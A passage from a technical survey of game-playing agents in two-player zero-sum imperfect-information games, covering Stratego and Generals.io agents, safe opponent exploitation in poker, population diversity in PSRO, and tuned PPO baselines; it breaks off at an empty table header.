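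penalty strength = 0.05/n^0.3

learning rate = 0.5/n^1.1, kept between 0.000005 and 0.0001

Training lasted about 42,000 iterations, so the penalty fell to about 0.002, a 24-fold reduction. The learning rate stayed at its maximum for about the first 2,300 iterations and ended at a twentieth of that value. In matching pennies, too, the permitted step size shrinks roughly in proportion to the penalty.

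Sokota and colleagues compare the penalty to an energy reserve. If the penalty falls too slowly, the agent remains weak. If it falls too quickly, the agent improves rapidly at first, but its play becomes too predictable. The agent then stops learning and is often easy to exploit. In experiments with three random seeds, keeping either the penalty or the learning rate constant substantially changed the results.

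The move network trains on at most a quarter of the moves, those whose results differed most from its predictions. This made each iteration about 2.5 times faster. It also improved the final agent, though the team can't fully explain why.

Reinforcement learning took one week on 16 H100 graphics processors (GPUs) and used 163 million games. Including the belief network described below, training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. DeepNash used about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimate that its training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million. This estimate relies partly on one DeepNash researcher's memory of how long training took, but even with a large error, DeepNash would still have cost far more.

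### One more update at play time

Ataraxos also searches before each move. A third network, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what Ataraxos can see. It trained for four days on four GPUs, using games that the finished agent played against itself, where the true pieces are known. The search has four steps:

1. Sample possible sets of hidden pieces from the belief network.
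2. Play out 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each, divided among the legal moves. After the first move, the move network plays both sides.
3. Estimate each legal move's value by averaging the network's evaluations of the resulting positions.
4. Use these values for one step of magnetic mirror descent, then pick a move at random from the updated policy.

The penalties limit how far the search can move the policy, because always choosing the move with the highest value would make Ataraxos predictable. The values are calculated for an opponent that plays like Ataraxos, so the highest-value move is a response to its own strategy. A one-move search fails in rock-paper-scissors for the same reason.

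Experiments with the search confirm how much this matters. The table gives Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search without the belief network (pieces inferred as if the opponent played at random) | 2,148 |
| Search without the magnet | 2,174 |
| Search without the penalty for leaving the move network's policy | 1,733 |

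The full search takes about 1.3 seconds per move on one GPU. Its rating has a margin of error of about 45 points, so the benefit of the magnet is uncertain. Removing the other penalty, however, clearly lowers the rating by a large amount. The search performs only a single update, which limits how much it can gain from more computing time.

### The Generals.io agent

In Generals.io, players expand across a grid, see only the cells around their own territory, and try to capture the opponent's general. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent using PPO with a bonus for random play. The agent always played against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. Training took seven days on four GPUs, less than a quarter of the GPU time that Ataraxos needed.

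An untrained agent almost never finds the enemy general, so it has little to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore started with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and increased the distance in five stages. They left out magnetic mirror descent's penalty for moving away from the previous policy because PPO already limits the size of each update. Training remained stable without it.

During two months on the public one-against-one ladder, the agent won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It also won 22 of 23 games against an earlier learned agent that had relied on human games, hand-designed rewards and a small population; the one loss was due to a connection failure. This is strong evidence that a population isn't necessary for superhuman play in this game, although win rates don't measure how exploitable the agent is.

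The agent that played on the ladder used a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand iterations. From iteration 4,000 onwards, this average beat the latest network in all three large training runs, by 65 Elo points on average. Ataraxos uses the same technique. Averaging parameters takes almost no extra compute, but it is not the same as averaging policies, so the equilibrium guarantee for average policies doesn't apply. Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains responses to opponents that the latest network no longer meets, which would make it a substitute for a pool of past opponents.

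Their results also suggest that the exact training schedule matters less than the Ataraxos team believed. Three combinations of schedules for the learning rate and the randomness bonus produced agents of similar strength, though each was run only once. All three reduced both quantities over time, so the results don't contradict the finding that Ataraxos needs some reduction.

### NashDreamer

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent depend on simulators that run millions of steps per second. NashDreamer, from Holeček and Lisý, is for games or simulations in which every real interaction uses a lot of resources. It learns a model of the game from real play, then trains the agent on real and imagined games using either R-NaD or magnetic mirror descent. This requires fewer real interactions but more computation.

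The model has to be trained on both players' actions. Otherwise it can't distinguish the rules of the game from the opponent's current strategy, and its predictions become inaccurate when that strategy changes. Each player's policy still uses only what that player can see.

In phantom tic-tac-toe, NashDreamer with R-NaD matched the final exploitability of R-NaD alone with about a quarter as many real interactions. In a 5-by-5 version of Battleship, trained attackers won 0.82 (summed over both seats) against NashDreamer with magnetic mirror descent, compared with 1.02 against magnetic mirror descent alone. NashDreamer did not improve R-NaD's results in Battleship. The 13-card Goofspiel improvement mentioned earlier was for R-NaD; magnetic mirror descent did not improve in that game.

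With its default settings, NashDreamer did worse than ordinary training in Leduc hold'em because the model never learned to represent the initial deal properly. Part of the training objective rewards the model for making its internal state predictable. Holeček and Lisý prove that the model can therefore do best by ignoring the outcome of a random event, such as which card a player receives. Weakening that part of the objective brought performance close to that of R-NaD trained on stored past games, but the model still sometimes dealt both players the same card.

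## Exploiting weak opponents at a bounded risk

The methods described so far aim for an equilibrium policy. Other researchers think this is the wrong target when opponents make mistakes, because an equilibrium policy gives up much of what it could win from them. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) reports an example from two-player limit hold'em. A near-equilibrium program won 93 mbb/g (thousandths of a big blind per game) against a badly flawed program called A60, while a policy trained to beat A60 won 2,170.

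Whether an agent should play an equilibrium policy depends on its opponent. *Why you should minimax in two player zero sum games*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that a rational opponent who can predict a player's policy will never let that player win more than the value of the game. An equilibrium policy guarantees that value, so no other policy can be expected to do better against such an opponent. This argument doesn't apply to an opponent who makes predictable mistakes.

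### The trade-off in rock-paper-scissors

Against the earlier opponent, who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper earns ¼ per round, while the uniform policy earns 0. But always playing paper loses 1 per round if the opponent switches to scissors. An obvious compromise is to play paper with probability q and follow the uniform policy otherwise, which earns q/4 per round against this opponent and has an exploitability of q.

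It is possible to do better, even in this small game. Simple mixing makes room for more paper by cutting rock and scissors equally. But rock protects against a switch to scissors, while scissors is the worst move against an opponent who favours rock. Cutting only scissors earns twice as much for the same risk:

| Agent's policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Winnings per round | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
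| Uniform: ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| Simple mixing with q = ⅓: 2/9, 5/9, 2/9 | 1/12 | ⅓ |
| Cutting only scissors: ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 1/6 | ⅓ |
| Always paper: 0, 1, 0 | ¼ | 1 |

Once the agent has stopped playing scissors, it can play more paper only by playing less rock, and its extra winnings per unit of added risk fall to a quarter of what they were. A small risk therefore earns more per unit than a large one. Matching pennies has no third action to give up first, so playing one side more always means playing the other less. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that in this game, any reduction in missed winnings adds at least as much risk.

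### Restricted Nash response

The restricted Nash response, a method by Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, finds efficient trade-offs in games too large to work out by hand. It takes a model of the opponent and modifies the game so that, before each hand, a hidden random draw forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p and otherwise lets the opponent play freely. An algorithm such as counterfactual regret minimization then solves the modified game, and the agent plays its side of the solution. With p = 0 the agent plays an ordinary equilibrium policy, and with p = 1 it plays a best response to the model.

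In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent plays all three moves with equal probability if p is below ⅔, because the opponent's free play can cancel the model's bias towards rock. Between ⅔ and 8/9, the agent plays rock with probability ⅓ and paper with probability ⅔, and above 8/9 it always plays paper.

Johanson and colleagues prove that no policy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than the restricted Nash response. When the opponent plays freely, it does as much damage as it can, so the agent loses its full exploitability ε. Another policy with an exploitability of at most ε would lose no more to the free opponent, so if it earned more against the model, it would also earn more in the modified game. That is impossible, because the restricted Nash response is already a best response in that game.

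Simple mixing is especially risky in larger games. A best response to a nearly sound opponent always takes whichever action is slightly better against the model, even if this makes the agent easy for other opponents to exploit. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured this risk in Leduc hold'em. Playing a best response half the time and an equilibrium otherwise earned 0.227 chips per hand, with an exploitability of up to 2.04. A variant of the restricted Nash response with p = ½ earned 0.193, with an exploitability of at most 0.143.

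Johanson and colleagues tested their method on seven limit hold'em programs, choosing p so that each response was exploitable for about 100 mbb/g. The table shows winnings in mbb/g. The best responses are approximate.

| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Restricted Nash response to this opponent | Best response to this opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 |
| A80 | 41 | 293 | 1,048 |
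| PsOpti6 | 123 | 234 | 330 |
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 |
| S1399 | 68 | 112 | 118 |
| S1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 |
| S2298 | 17 | 31 | 33 |

Against programs they were not designed for, the best responses all lost on average, in one case by 472 mbb/g, while the restricted Nash responses all won, by an average of 7 to 57 mbb/g. However, the near-equilibrium program won more than each restricted Nash response against the same opponents, sometimes only slightly, so using the wrong model still reduces winnings.

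An agent can also choose among several responses during a match. Johanson and colleagues gave one agent four restricted Nash responses and an algorithm that favours whichever has been winning. In 1,000-hand matches against two independently developed programs, the agent won more than the near-equilibrium program did. It did poorly when the four responses were best responses instead.

These exploitability figures apply only within a card abstraction, so exploitability in the full game could be much higher.

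### Models built from few observations

The proof that these trade-offs are the best possible assumes the model is correct. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) estimated a model from observed games of an overly aggressive program called Orange. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real Orange.

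The model was unreliable in situations where Orange had rarely or never acted. It assumed that Orange would call if it had no observations, and when it had only a few, the observed frequencies were mostly noise. Even a million games of Orange against itself did not help, because Orange avoided many situations that a different opponent could force it into. The researchers got better data by having Orange play a program that never folds.

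Their solution, the data-biased response, uses a separate value of p for each information state:

p = P × n/(n + c)

Here n is the number of times the opponent has acted in that state, P is the maximum confidence and c is a constant. With P = 1 and c = 1, one observation gives p = 0.5 and nine give p = 0.9. In states with no observations, p is zero, so the method assumes a worst-case opponent there.

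A similar rule, in which confidence rises linearly until the tenth observation, worked with any amount of data. With only 100 or 1,000 games, the responses gained very little, but they also added little risk when P was below 1. They remained useful when the data came from Orange playing itself.

More careful modelling cannot make up for a lack of evidence. Li and Huang's statistical test requires about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent chooses an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but an 800-hand match provides only tens of observations for each type of situation. Their agent deviated from equilibrium against just one of 12 subtly flawed opponents in matches of that length, and against seven in 5,000-hand matches.

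### Risking only the opponent's gifts

A restricted Nash response accepts some risk in every game, even if the opponent has made no mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, instead let an agent risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that an opponent's strategy is a gift if it is not a best response to some equilibrium policy of the agent, in which case that policy earns more than the value of the game.

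The agent keeps a budget k, which starts at zero, and repeats two steps:

1. It chooses a policy whose exploitability is at most k.
2. After the round, it adds to k the policy's expected winnings against the opponent's observed play, minus the value of the game.

The agent bases its risk budget on expected winnings, so lucky cards do not inflate it. In poker, one hand reveals only part of the opponent's strategy, so the agent assumes that the opponent would have played whatever would hurt the agent most in every situation that did not arise.

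The budget cannot become negative, because a policy with exploitability of at most k cannot lose more than k relative to the value of the game. The agent's expected total over the match is therefore at least what an equilibrium policy guarantees. One version of the algorithm plays an equilibrium until the budget covers the risk of a full best response.

Some weak opponents never give gifts. In rock-paper-scissors, every move breaks even against the uniform policy, so even an opponent who always plays rock adds nothing to the budget, and the agent has to keep playing uniformly forever. In the version with a dud move that loses to the other three, an opponent who plays the dud gives the agent a budget of 1. The agent can then play paper with certainty. If the opponent plays scissors, the budget returns to zero and the agent has broken even overall.

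Kuhn poker has a similar problem. Averaged over the two seats, every equilibrium policy only breaks even against a player who bets and calls only with the highest card, whereas a best response would win a quarter of a chip per hand.

Starting the agent with a budget of 1 instead of 0 avoids this problem. The same accounting then limits its expected loss to 1 over a match of any length, and successful exploitation increases the budget. In a related result, *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that combining regret minimization with equilibrium play can exploit weak opponents in repeated zero-sum games at essentially no expected risk.

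Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium policy, which is unavailable in large games. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting policy. The agent then earns credit whenever an opponent fails to exploit it fully. It can therefore exploit opponents more often, but it is only guaranteed to do no worse than its starting policy's worst case.

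Learning about an opponent can also require risky play, since a hand that ends in a fold may not reveal the opponent's cards. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same limit on worst-case losses to the policies an agent uses to gather information.

### Safe exploitation with search

Recomputing a response for the whole game whenever the model changes is too slow in large games. Safe Exploitation Search, from Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, recomputes only the current subgame. For each hand the opponent might hold, it calculates how much the new policy reduces that hand's value compared with the precomputed policy. It then maximizes

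α × (average reduction) + (1 − α) × (smallest reduction)

The average weights each hand by its probability, estimated from the opponent's play so far. With α = 0, the method is ordinary safe subgame solving, and a higher α gives the estimate more weight.

If the precomputed hand values are off by at most Δ, the search produces a policy at most 2Δ/(1 − (2τ + 1)α) more exploitable than the best policy that changes only the subgames. τ is the largest relative difference between a hand's estimated probability and its probability at equilibrium, so it is at least 1 if the estimate doubles the probability of any hand. With τ = 1 and α = 0.2, the bound is 5Δ, compared with 2Δ for ordinary safe solving, and at α = ⅓ there is no bound at all. The guarantee is therefore weakest against opponents who seem to play very differently from equilibrium, and these are often the most attractive to exploit.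 The method also exploits only mistakes made before the subgame, since it assumes the opponent plays perfectly from then on.

A later search method, from *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024), uses a standard similar to Jeary and Turrini's. The agent must be no more exploitable than if it had not tried to exploit anyone.

### AlphaExploitem

AlphaExploitem learns to exploit opponents without an explicit limit on risk. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, reads a record of all previous hands against the current opponent. Its summary helps the agent choose actions in the next hand. The agent trains with PPO against three groups of opponents:

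- a league of its strongest past versions
- a buffer of other past versions, which may have different weaknesses
- hand-written weak players, such as one that almost always raises and one that almost always folds

The table gives average winnings per hand against the weak players from training and against new ones. The averages for best responses come from the figures *AlphaExploitem* reports for individual opponents.

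| Policy | Kuhn, familiar | Kuhn, new | Leduc, familiar | Leduc, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without past hands | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| AlphaExploitem | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Best response to each opponent | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1.53 | 1.92 |

In Leduc poker, the agent won more than twice as much as an equilibrium policy, even against new opponents. It could do this only with the record of past hands, which is good evidence that it adapts to individual opponents. The results against new opponents in Kuhn poker were much less impressive.

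AlphaExploitem came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy in Leduc. This shows that it can recognize a strong opponent or at least avoid large losses to one, but not that it is hard to exploit, since *AlphaExploitem* reports no results against an opponent trained to beat the agent. All but one of the weak players use a fixed strategy. The exception is a Kuhn poker player that switches between two styles every 50 hands, regardless of what the agent does.

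### Feigned weakness

An opponent can manipulate an agent that adapts to it by feigning a weakness, waiting for the agent to respond and then punishing the response. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent that plays rock a hundred times against a uniform policy breaks even on average. If the agent then switches to always playing paper, the opponent can win every round with scissors until the agent reacts.

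Ganzfried and Sandholm's budget makes such a trick unprofitable, because the opponent must first lose money in expectation to increase the budget and can never win back more than that. In exchange for this protection, the agent ignores weaknesses that produce no gifts.

Li and Huang's agent limits the risk in each hand instead. It models only the deviations from equilibrium that its statistical test has confirmed, then computes responses for several values of p. Before using a response, it calculates the response's exact exploitability and rejects the response if its exploitability exceeds a limit, such as 0.15 chips per hand. An incorrect model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't raise its exploitability above the limit.

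They tested this in Leduc against an opponent that feigned a large weakness and switched to a best response once the agent tried to exploit it. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the limit. However, the limit also greatly reduces what the agent can win from weak opponents. Against 24 flawed opponents, it won 0.209 chips per hand by the end of 800-hand matches, while best responses would have won 1.169. The limit applies to each hand separately, so the worst-case total loss grows with the length of the match.

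The safety check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it requires an exact best response, which is infeasible to compute in no-limit hold'em. A trained attacker cannot replace it, because an attacker gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which cannot prove that a policy is within the limit.

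## Whether diverse populations are less exploitable

PSRO and league training both rely on a population that covers many ways of playing. AlphaStar got much of its variety from human games. Without such data, researchers can reward new policies for differing from the old ones. Whether this makes a population harder to exploit depends partly on how they define difference.

### What diversity can mean

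In the simplest sense, two policies differ if they choose different actions in the same situations. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) describes each policy by its actions in a sample of situations. The average distance between pairs of policies is an obvious score for a whole population's diversity, but it can favour duplicates. For example, if four policies are placed on a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance is 0.67 with two identical policies at each end, but only 0.56 with all four evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

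Parker-Holder and colleagues instead measure diversity with a determinant. They make a table of how similar each policy is to every other, with 1 for identical policies. The determinant of this table is 1 if no two policies have anything in common and 0 if any two are identical. They use it to help agents explore in single-agent tasks and do not study exploitability.

Policies can also differ in their results. Let M be PSRO's payoff table, so that M(i, j) is what policy i wins on average from policy j, and let p be the equilibrium mixture over the population. Balduzzi and colleagues, who split games into transitive and cyclic parts, define effective diversity as

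Σ p(i) p(j) max(M(i, j), 0)

where the sum runs over all pairs. Only wins count, and only between policies that the equilibrium uses. In rock-paper-scissors, three of the nine pairings are wins worth 1, so the score is ⅓.

Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, apply the determinant idea to results. Imagine drawing a random group of policies, where groups with more varied results are more likely. Their measure is the average size of that group, which equals

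Σ e/(1 + e)

summed over the eigenvalues e of MMᵀ. For rock-paper-scissors the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, so the score is 1.5. Near-copies add little to it. A policy that plays rock 99% of the time and scissors 1% barely raises the score of a population that already has one with a 98–2 split.

The last notion is the policy hull, the set of all policies a player can produce by mixing members of the population. For example, the hull of rock and paper contains every mixture of those two moves but no policy that ever plays scissors.

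### RPS-X

A four-strategy game shows how badly a diversity rule can fail. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) extend rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy that earns a payoff of 2/5 against each of the other three, so always playing it is the equilibrium. Perez Nieves and colleagues call this game RPS-X.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a variant, rectified PSRO, to increase effective diversity. It trains each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against the policies it beats or ties, so that it builds on its strengths and ignores its weaknesses. Starting from rock, rectified PSRO adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium of the restricted game becomes ⅓ each. Rock then trains against an equal mix of rock and scissors. Against that mix, rock earns ½ and the fourth strategy earns only 2/5, so the best response is rock, which is already in the population.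 The same happens for paper and scissors, so the algorithm stops without adding the fourth strategy, which earns 2/5 against every mixture the algorithm has found.

Ordinary PSRO avoids this failure because it trains against all three moves at once. Against that mix, rock, paper and scissors each break even, while the fourth strategy earns 2/5. The failure therefore comes from the rule meant to promote diversity.

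Applying the two formulas to RPS-X gives these scores:

| Population | Effective diversity | Average group size | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | ⅓ | 1.50 | 2/5 |
| All four strategies | 0 | 2.15 | 0 |
| Fourth strategy only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Effective diversity falls to zero when the fourth strategy is added, because the equilibrium then consists of that strategy alone. The determinant-based score moves in the right direction between the first two rows, but both measures fail on the last row. A population of one policy can be impossible to exploit despite having no diversity, so diversity is at best a way of finding an equilibrium.

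Rectified PSRO has failed in other games too. McAleer and colleagues found that it rarely converged in randomly generated games and never reached low exploitability in Leduc hold'em.

### What a larger policy hull guarantees

The policy hull is the only one of these notions with a proven link to population exploitability. Enlarging the hull cannot raise population exploitability, because the old mixtures remain available. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves this, and also that population exploitability is zero exactly when the players' hulls contain an equilibrium.

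They then show that choosing by measures based on results can lead to the wrong addition. In their example, player 2 plays ordinary rock-paper-scissors, while player 1 also has a stronger version of each move. The table gives player 1's winnings.

| Player 1's policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors (in the population) | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Strong rock (in the population) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
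| Strong paper (in the population) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: strong scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half strong rock | ½ | −1 | 1 |

Player 2's population so far contains only rock, paper and an even mix of them. Against these, strong scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors, so it adds no new results. The other candidate does get new results, but only by doing worse, and it is never better than strong rock. Adding it leaves player 1 with a guaranteed 1/5 per game, while adding strong scissors raises the guarantee to 1/3, the value of the game.

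However, ordinary PSRO has the same guarantee as the hull, since it keeps its old policies, and a larger hull may not reduce exploitability. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors with the dud move that loses to the other three, and the population is rock and paper, with a population exploitability of ⅓. Adding scissors cuts this to zero, while adding the dud leaves it at ⅓. Both moves are equally unlike anything in the population, so a measure of distance gives no basis for choosing between them.

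### Rewarding distance from the hull

Yao and colleagues nevertheless use distance as a bonus. In their algorithm, PSD-PSRO, each new policy maximizes

(winnings against the opponent's mixture) + λ × (distance to the nearest policy in the hull)

The distance is the average KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in the situations that arise during play. Finding the nearest policy exactly takes a lot of computation, so the algorithm compares the new policy with a sample of mixtures. This takes about 8% of the running time.

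The weight λ matters a great deal. In Leduc hold'em, the final populations had these exploitabilities, averaged over three runs:

| Weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

The benefit of a moderate bonus is well outside the margin of error. It is less clear that a weight of 5 is worse than no bonus, because the result for that weight has a standard error of 0.062. Even the lowest exploitability is high for Leduc poker, where neural fictitious self-play reached 0.06, though the training budgets were different.

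In another of Yao and colleagues' games, each player picks a point on a plane and has to cover seven separate regions to avoid being exploited. Exploitability fell from 0.409 without a bonus for new policies to 0.017 with a bonus weight of 2, and was 0.082 with a weight of 50. Ordinary PSRO gets stuck in part of the plane, so even too large a bonus is better than none. They offer no way to choose the weight in advance.

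Huang and Lian (2024) argue in *Conflux-PSRO* that such bonuses pull the learner away from winning and can produce a varied but weak population. They say that in complex games, exploitability then falls slowly until the learner has explored the available policies. This seems a plausible explanation for the poor result at a weight of 5. Their method instead combines the strengths of existing policies by choosing among them in each state.

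Some striking results for diversity come from a table of 888 policies trained for StarCraft II. Perez Nieves and colleagues used fewer than 50 of these policies to reach the lowest exploitability of the methods they compared. But the test only includes opponents that are mixtures of the same 888 policies, so it is good evidence that a diversity bonus finds a strong subset quickly but almost no evidence of how that subset would do against a newly trained StarCraft agent.

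### Choosing additions by their effect

If the aim is low population exploitability, one could estimate it directly for each possible addition. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, do this in four steps:

1. Choose several mixtures over the current population, one from the usual solver and the rest at random.
2. Train a response to each mixture, using one network that takes the mixture as an input.
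3. Estimate the population exploitability that would result from adding each response, by training an opponent against the expanded population's mixture as in anytime PSRO.
4. Add the response with the lowest estimate, together with the opponent that attacked its mixture.

The argument for the extra work is a worst-case theorem. For any rule that picks the training mixture using only the payoffs between existing policies, there is a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy before reaching it.

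Their experiments also retest PSD-PSRO. The table shows estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel after equal numbers of training steps, counting those Global PSRO uses for selection.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSD-PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| PSRO, uniform mixture | 0.500 | 0.230 |
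| PSD-PSRO, uniform mixture | 0.554 | 0.149 |

With the smallest budget, the diversity bonus made PSRO worse for all four methods Zhang and colleagues tried for choosing the mixture. With the largest budget, it helped for all but the equilibrium mixture, which Yao and colleagues had used in their experiments. A diversity bonus thus seems to help only when the budget is large, if at all.

Global PSRO also had lower population exploitability than PSRO and PSD-PSRO in Leduc poker, but ordinary PSRO was slightly better in Kuhn poker. The Goofspiel figures rely on learned opponents, so the true values could be higher.

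Zhang and colleagues then added a diversity bonus to the second step, with a random weight between 0 and 0.1. The bonus helped most in Leduc, and its effects elsewhere were small or inconsistent. Removing the selection step hurt performance much more than the bonus helped. Performance dropped sharply both when they picked one of the same candidates at random and when the usual solver supplied the only candidate. Varied candidates seem to help mainly when the choice among them depends on something other than variety.

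### A test with newly trained attackers

In these studies, the agent plays a mixture of the population. A diverse population can also provide opponents for training a single agent. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this use in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* by training new attackers against the finished agent and counting the steps they needed to start winning.

Their protagonist trains against n opponents that differ only in their random starting weights. Every agent trains for 25 million steps, so training with 80 opponents takes about 2 billion steps in total, 81 times as many as training the protagonist alone. They trained five protagonists per setting, and three attackers against each protagonist for up to 50 million steps.

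The first game was a zero-sum version of laser tag on a grid. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents trained by self-play. Training against 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally increased this number, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. With 80 opponents, the defender needed about 80 times as much training as with self-play, and attackers needed nearly twice as many steps to beat it.

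Attackers that kept training still beat the population-trained agents on average, as in the later Street Fighter experiment. But their average results against self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play eventually looked more robust. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against self-play agents is less stable. The self-play agents ranged from easy to hard to beat. An average over attackers is also a poor guide to the worst case.

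In the second game, Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. Attacks on self-play agents failed until Czempin and Gleave added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless signals. With the channel, attackers playing as the defender scored almost twice as much as the defender from self-play. Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this weakness, and using 4, 8 or 16 did not help further.

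Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, whereas laser tag allows many variations. That is plausible, but they did not count the strategies in either game. They also did not give self-play the same total computation as the population, reasoning that further self-play rarely helps once an agent has converged.

### Diminishing returns in robot control

The number of useful opponents was also small in a study of simulated walking robots. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) trained robot controllers against adversaries that add small disturbances to the robot's actions. In their example, a robot walks east while a single adversary always blows wind from the north. The robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or comes from the south. With several adversaries, it has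 to prepare for either direction.

Controllers trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Controllers trained against three adversaries did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. The table gives average rewards when the experimenters changed the friction of different body parts, which no adversary had done in training.

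| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

For Hopper, robustness peaked at three adversaries and then roughly declined up to eleven, the largest number that fit in memory. One possible reason is that Vinitsky and colleagues kept the total training steps constant, so each adversary in a larger population trained for fewer steps and was weaker. Czempin and Gleave avoided this by training every opponent in full, which may be why they still saw gains at much larger population sizes. Another possible reason is that small disturbances to a robot's actions allow less variety in strategy than a two-player game does.

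The robot study is also a milder test of exploitability, because its adversaries from other runs had learned to disturb a different controller. Czempin and Gleave trained their attackers directly against the agent being tested.

### When diversity helps

Diversity helps most when a learner would otherwise keep meeting the same kind of opponent or finding the same kind of response. Ordinary PSRO missed whole regions of the plane in Yao and colleagues' game, and robots trained against a single adversary adapted to one kind of disturbance. In both cases, a little variety brought a large improvement. Once the population covers the main strategies, more variety mostly takes computation away from making each policy stronger.

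The number of opponents needed probably depends more on how many distinct strategies a game has than on the game's size. Two opponents were enough in Simple Push and three adversaries were enough for Hopper, while 80 opponents did not make agents secure in laser tag. Under the spinning-top hypothesis, the number needed should shrink as players approach perfect play. Nobody can currently calculate this number in advance for a large game, so the practical option is to keep adding opponents until newly trained attackers no longer beat the agent more easily than before.

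It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires a population. Vinitsky and colleagues ask, but did not test, whether a single adversary would do as well if it could randomize between strategies, for example by applying a north wind in some episodes and a south wind in others. If so, training one suitably random policy could give the same protection without training many.

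## Game-theoretic algorithms against tuned policy gradients

If one suitably random policy can replace a population of opponents, neural agents may not need populations, averaging or regret estimates. Rudolph and colleagues made this idea testable with the policy gradient hypothesis, which states that well-tuned generic policy gradient methods, such as PPO, do at least as well as neural methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). The hypothesis covers only two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information, and only methods that learn by playing, without a model of the game.

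### Why PPO had a bad reputation

Researchers had long assumed that ordinary reinforcement learning fails in these games because self-play goes in cycles. Papers typically included PPO only as a weak baseline. The success of magnetic mirror descent (MMD) made Rudolph and colleagues doubt that assumption. Like MMD, PPO can keep the policy somewhat random and limit the size of each update, though by a different rule.

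They suspected that earlier studies had run PPO with bad settings, especially for the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random. In their own tests, policy gradient methods did best on average with a bonus weight between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Such low values make sense for a single agent, which needs randomness mainly to explore, but in a game like rock-paper-scissors the final policy also has to be random.

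### Five games large enough to be informative

Earlier studies could not settle the question, because they mostly measured exact exploitability in tiny games or played matches in large ones. Most used Leduc hold'em. Among the earlier papers Rudolph and colleagues list, the largest game with an exact exploitability measurement had 24,576 information states.

A method can do well in such a game and badly in a large one, or the reverse. An agent visits every state of a small game many times, so success depends on learning very precise probabilities. In a large game, the agent has to play well in a vast number of states it never saw in training, even if its probabilities are slightly off.

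When agents in large games beat one another in cycles, the method that looks best in matches depends on which other agents are included. Cycles also make tuning harder, because settings that beat one opponent may lose to another. Each paper chooses its own opponents, so readers can't compare results across papers.

Rudolph and colleagues therefore wrote fast exploitability calculations for five larger games:

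| Game | Information states (millions) | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|
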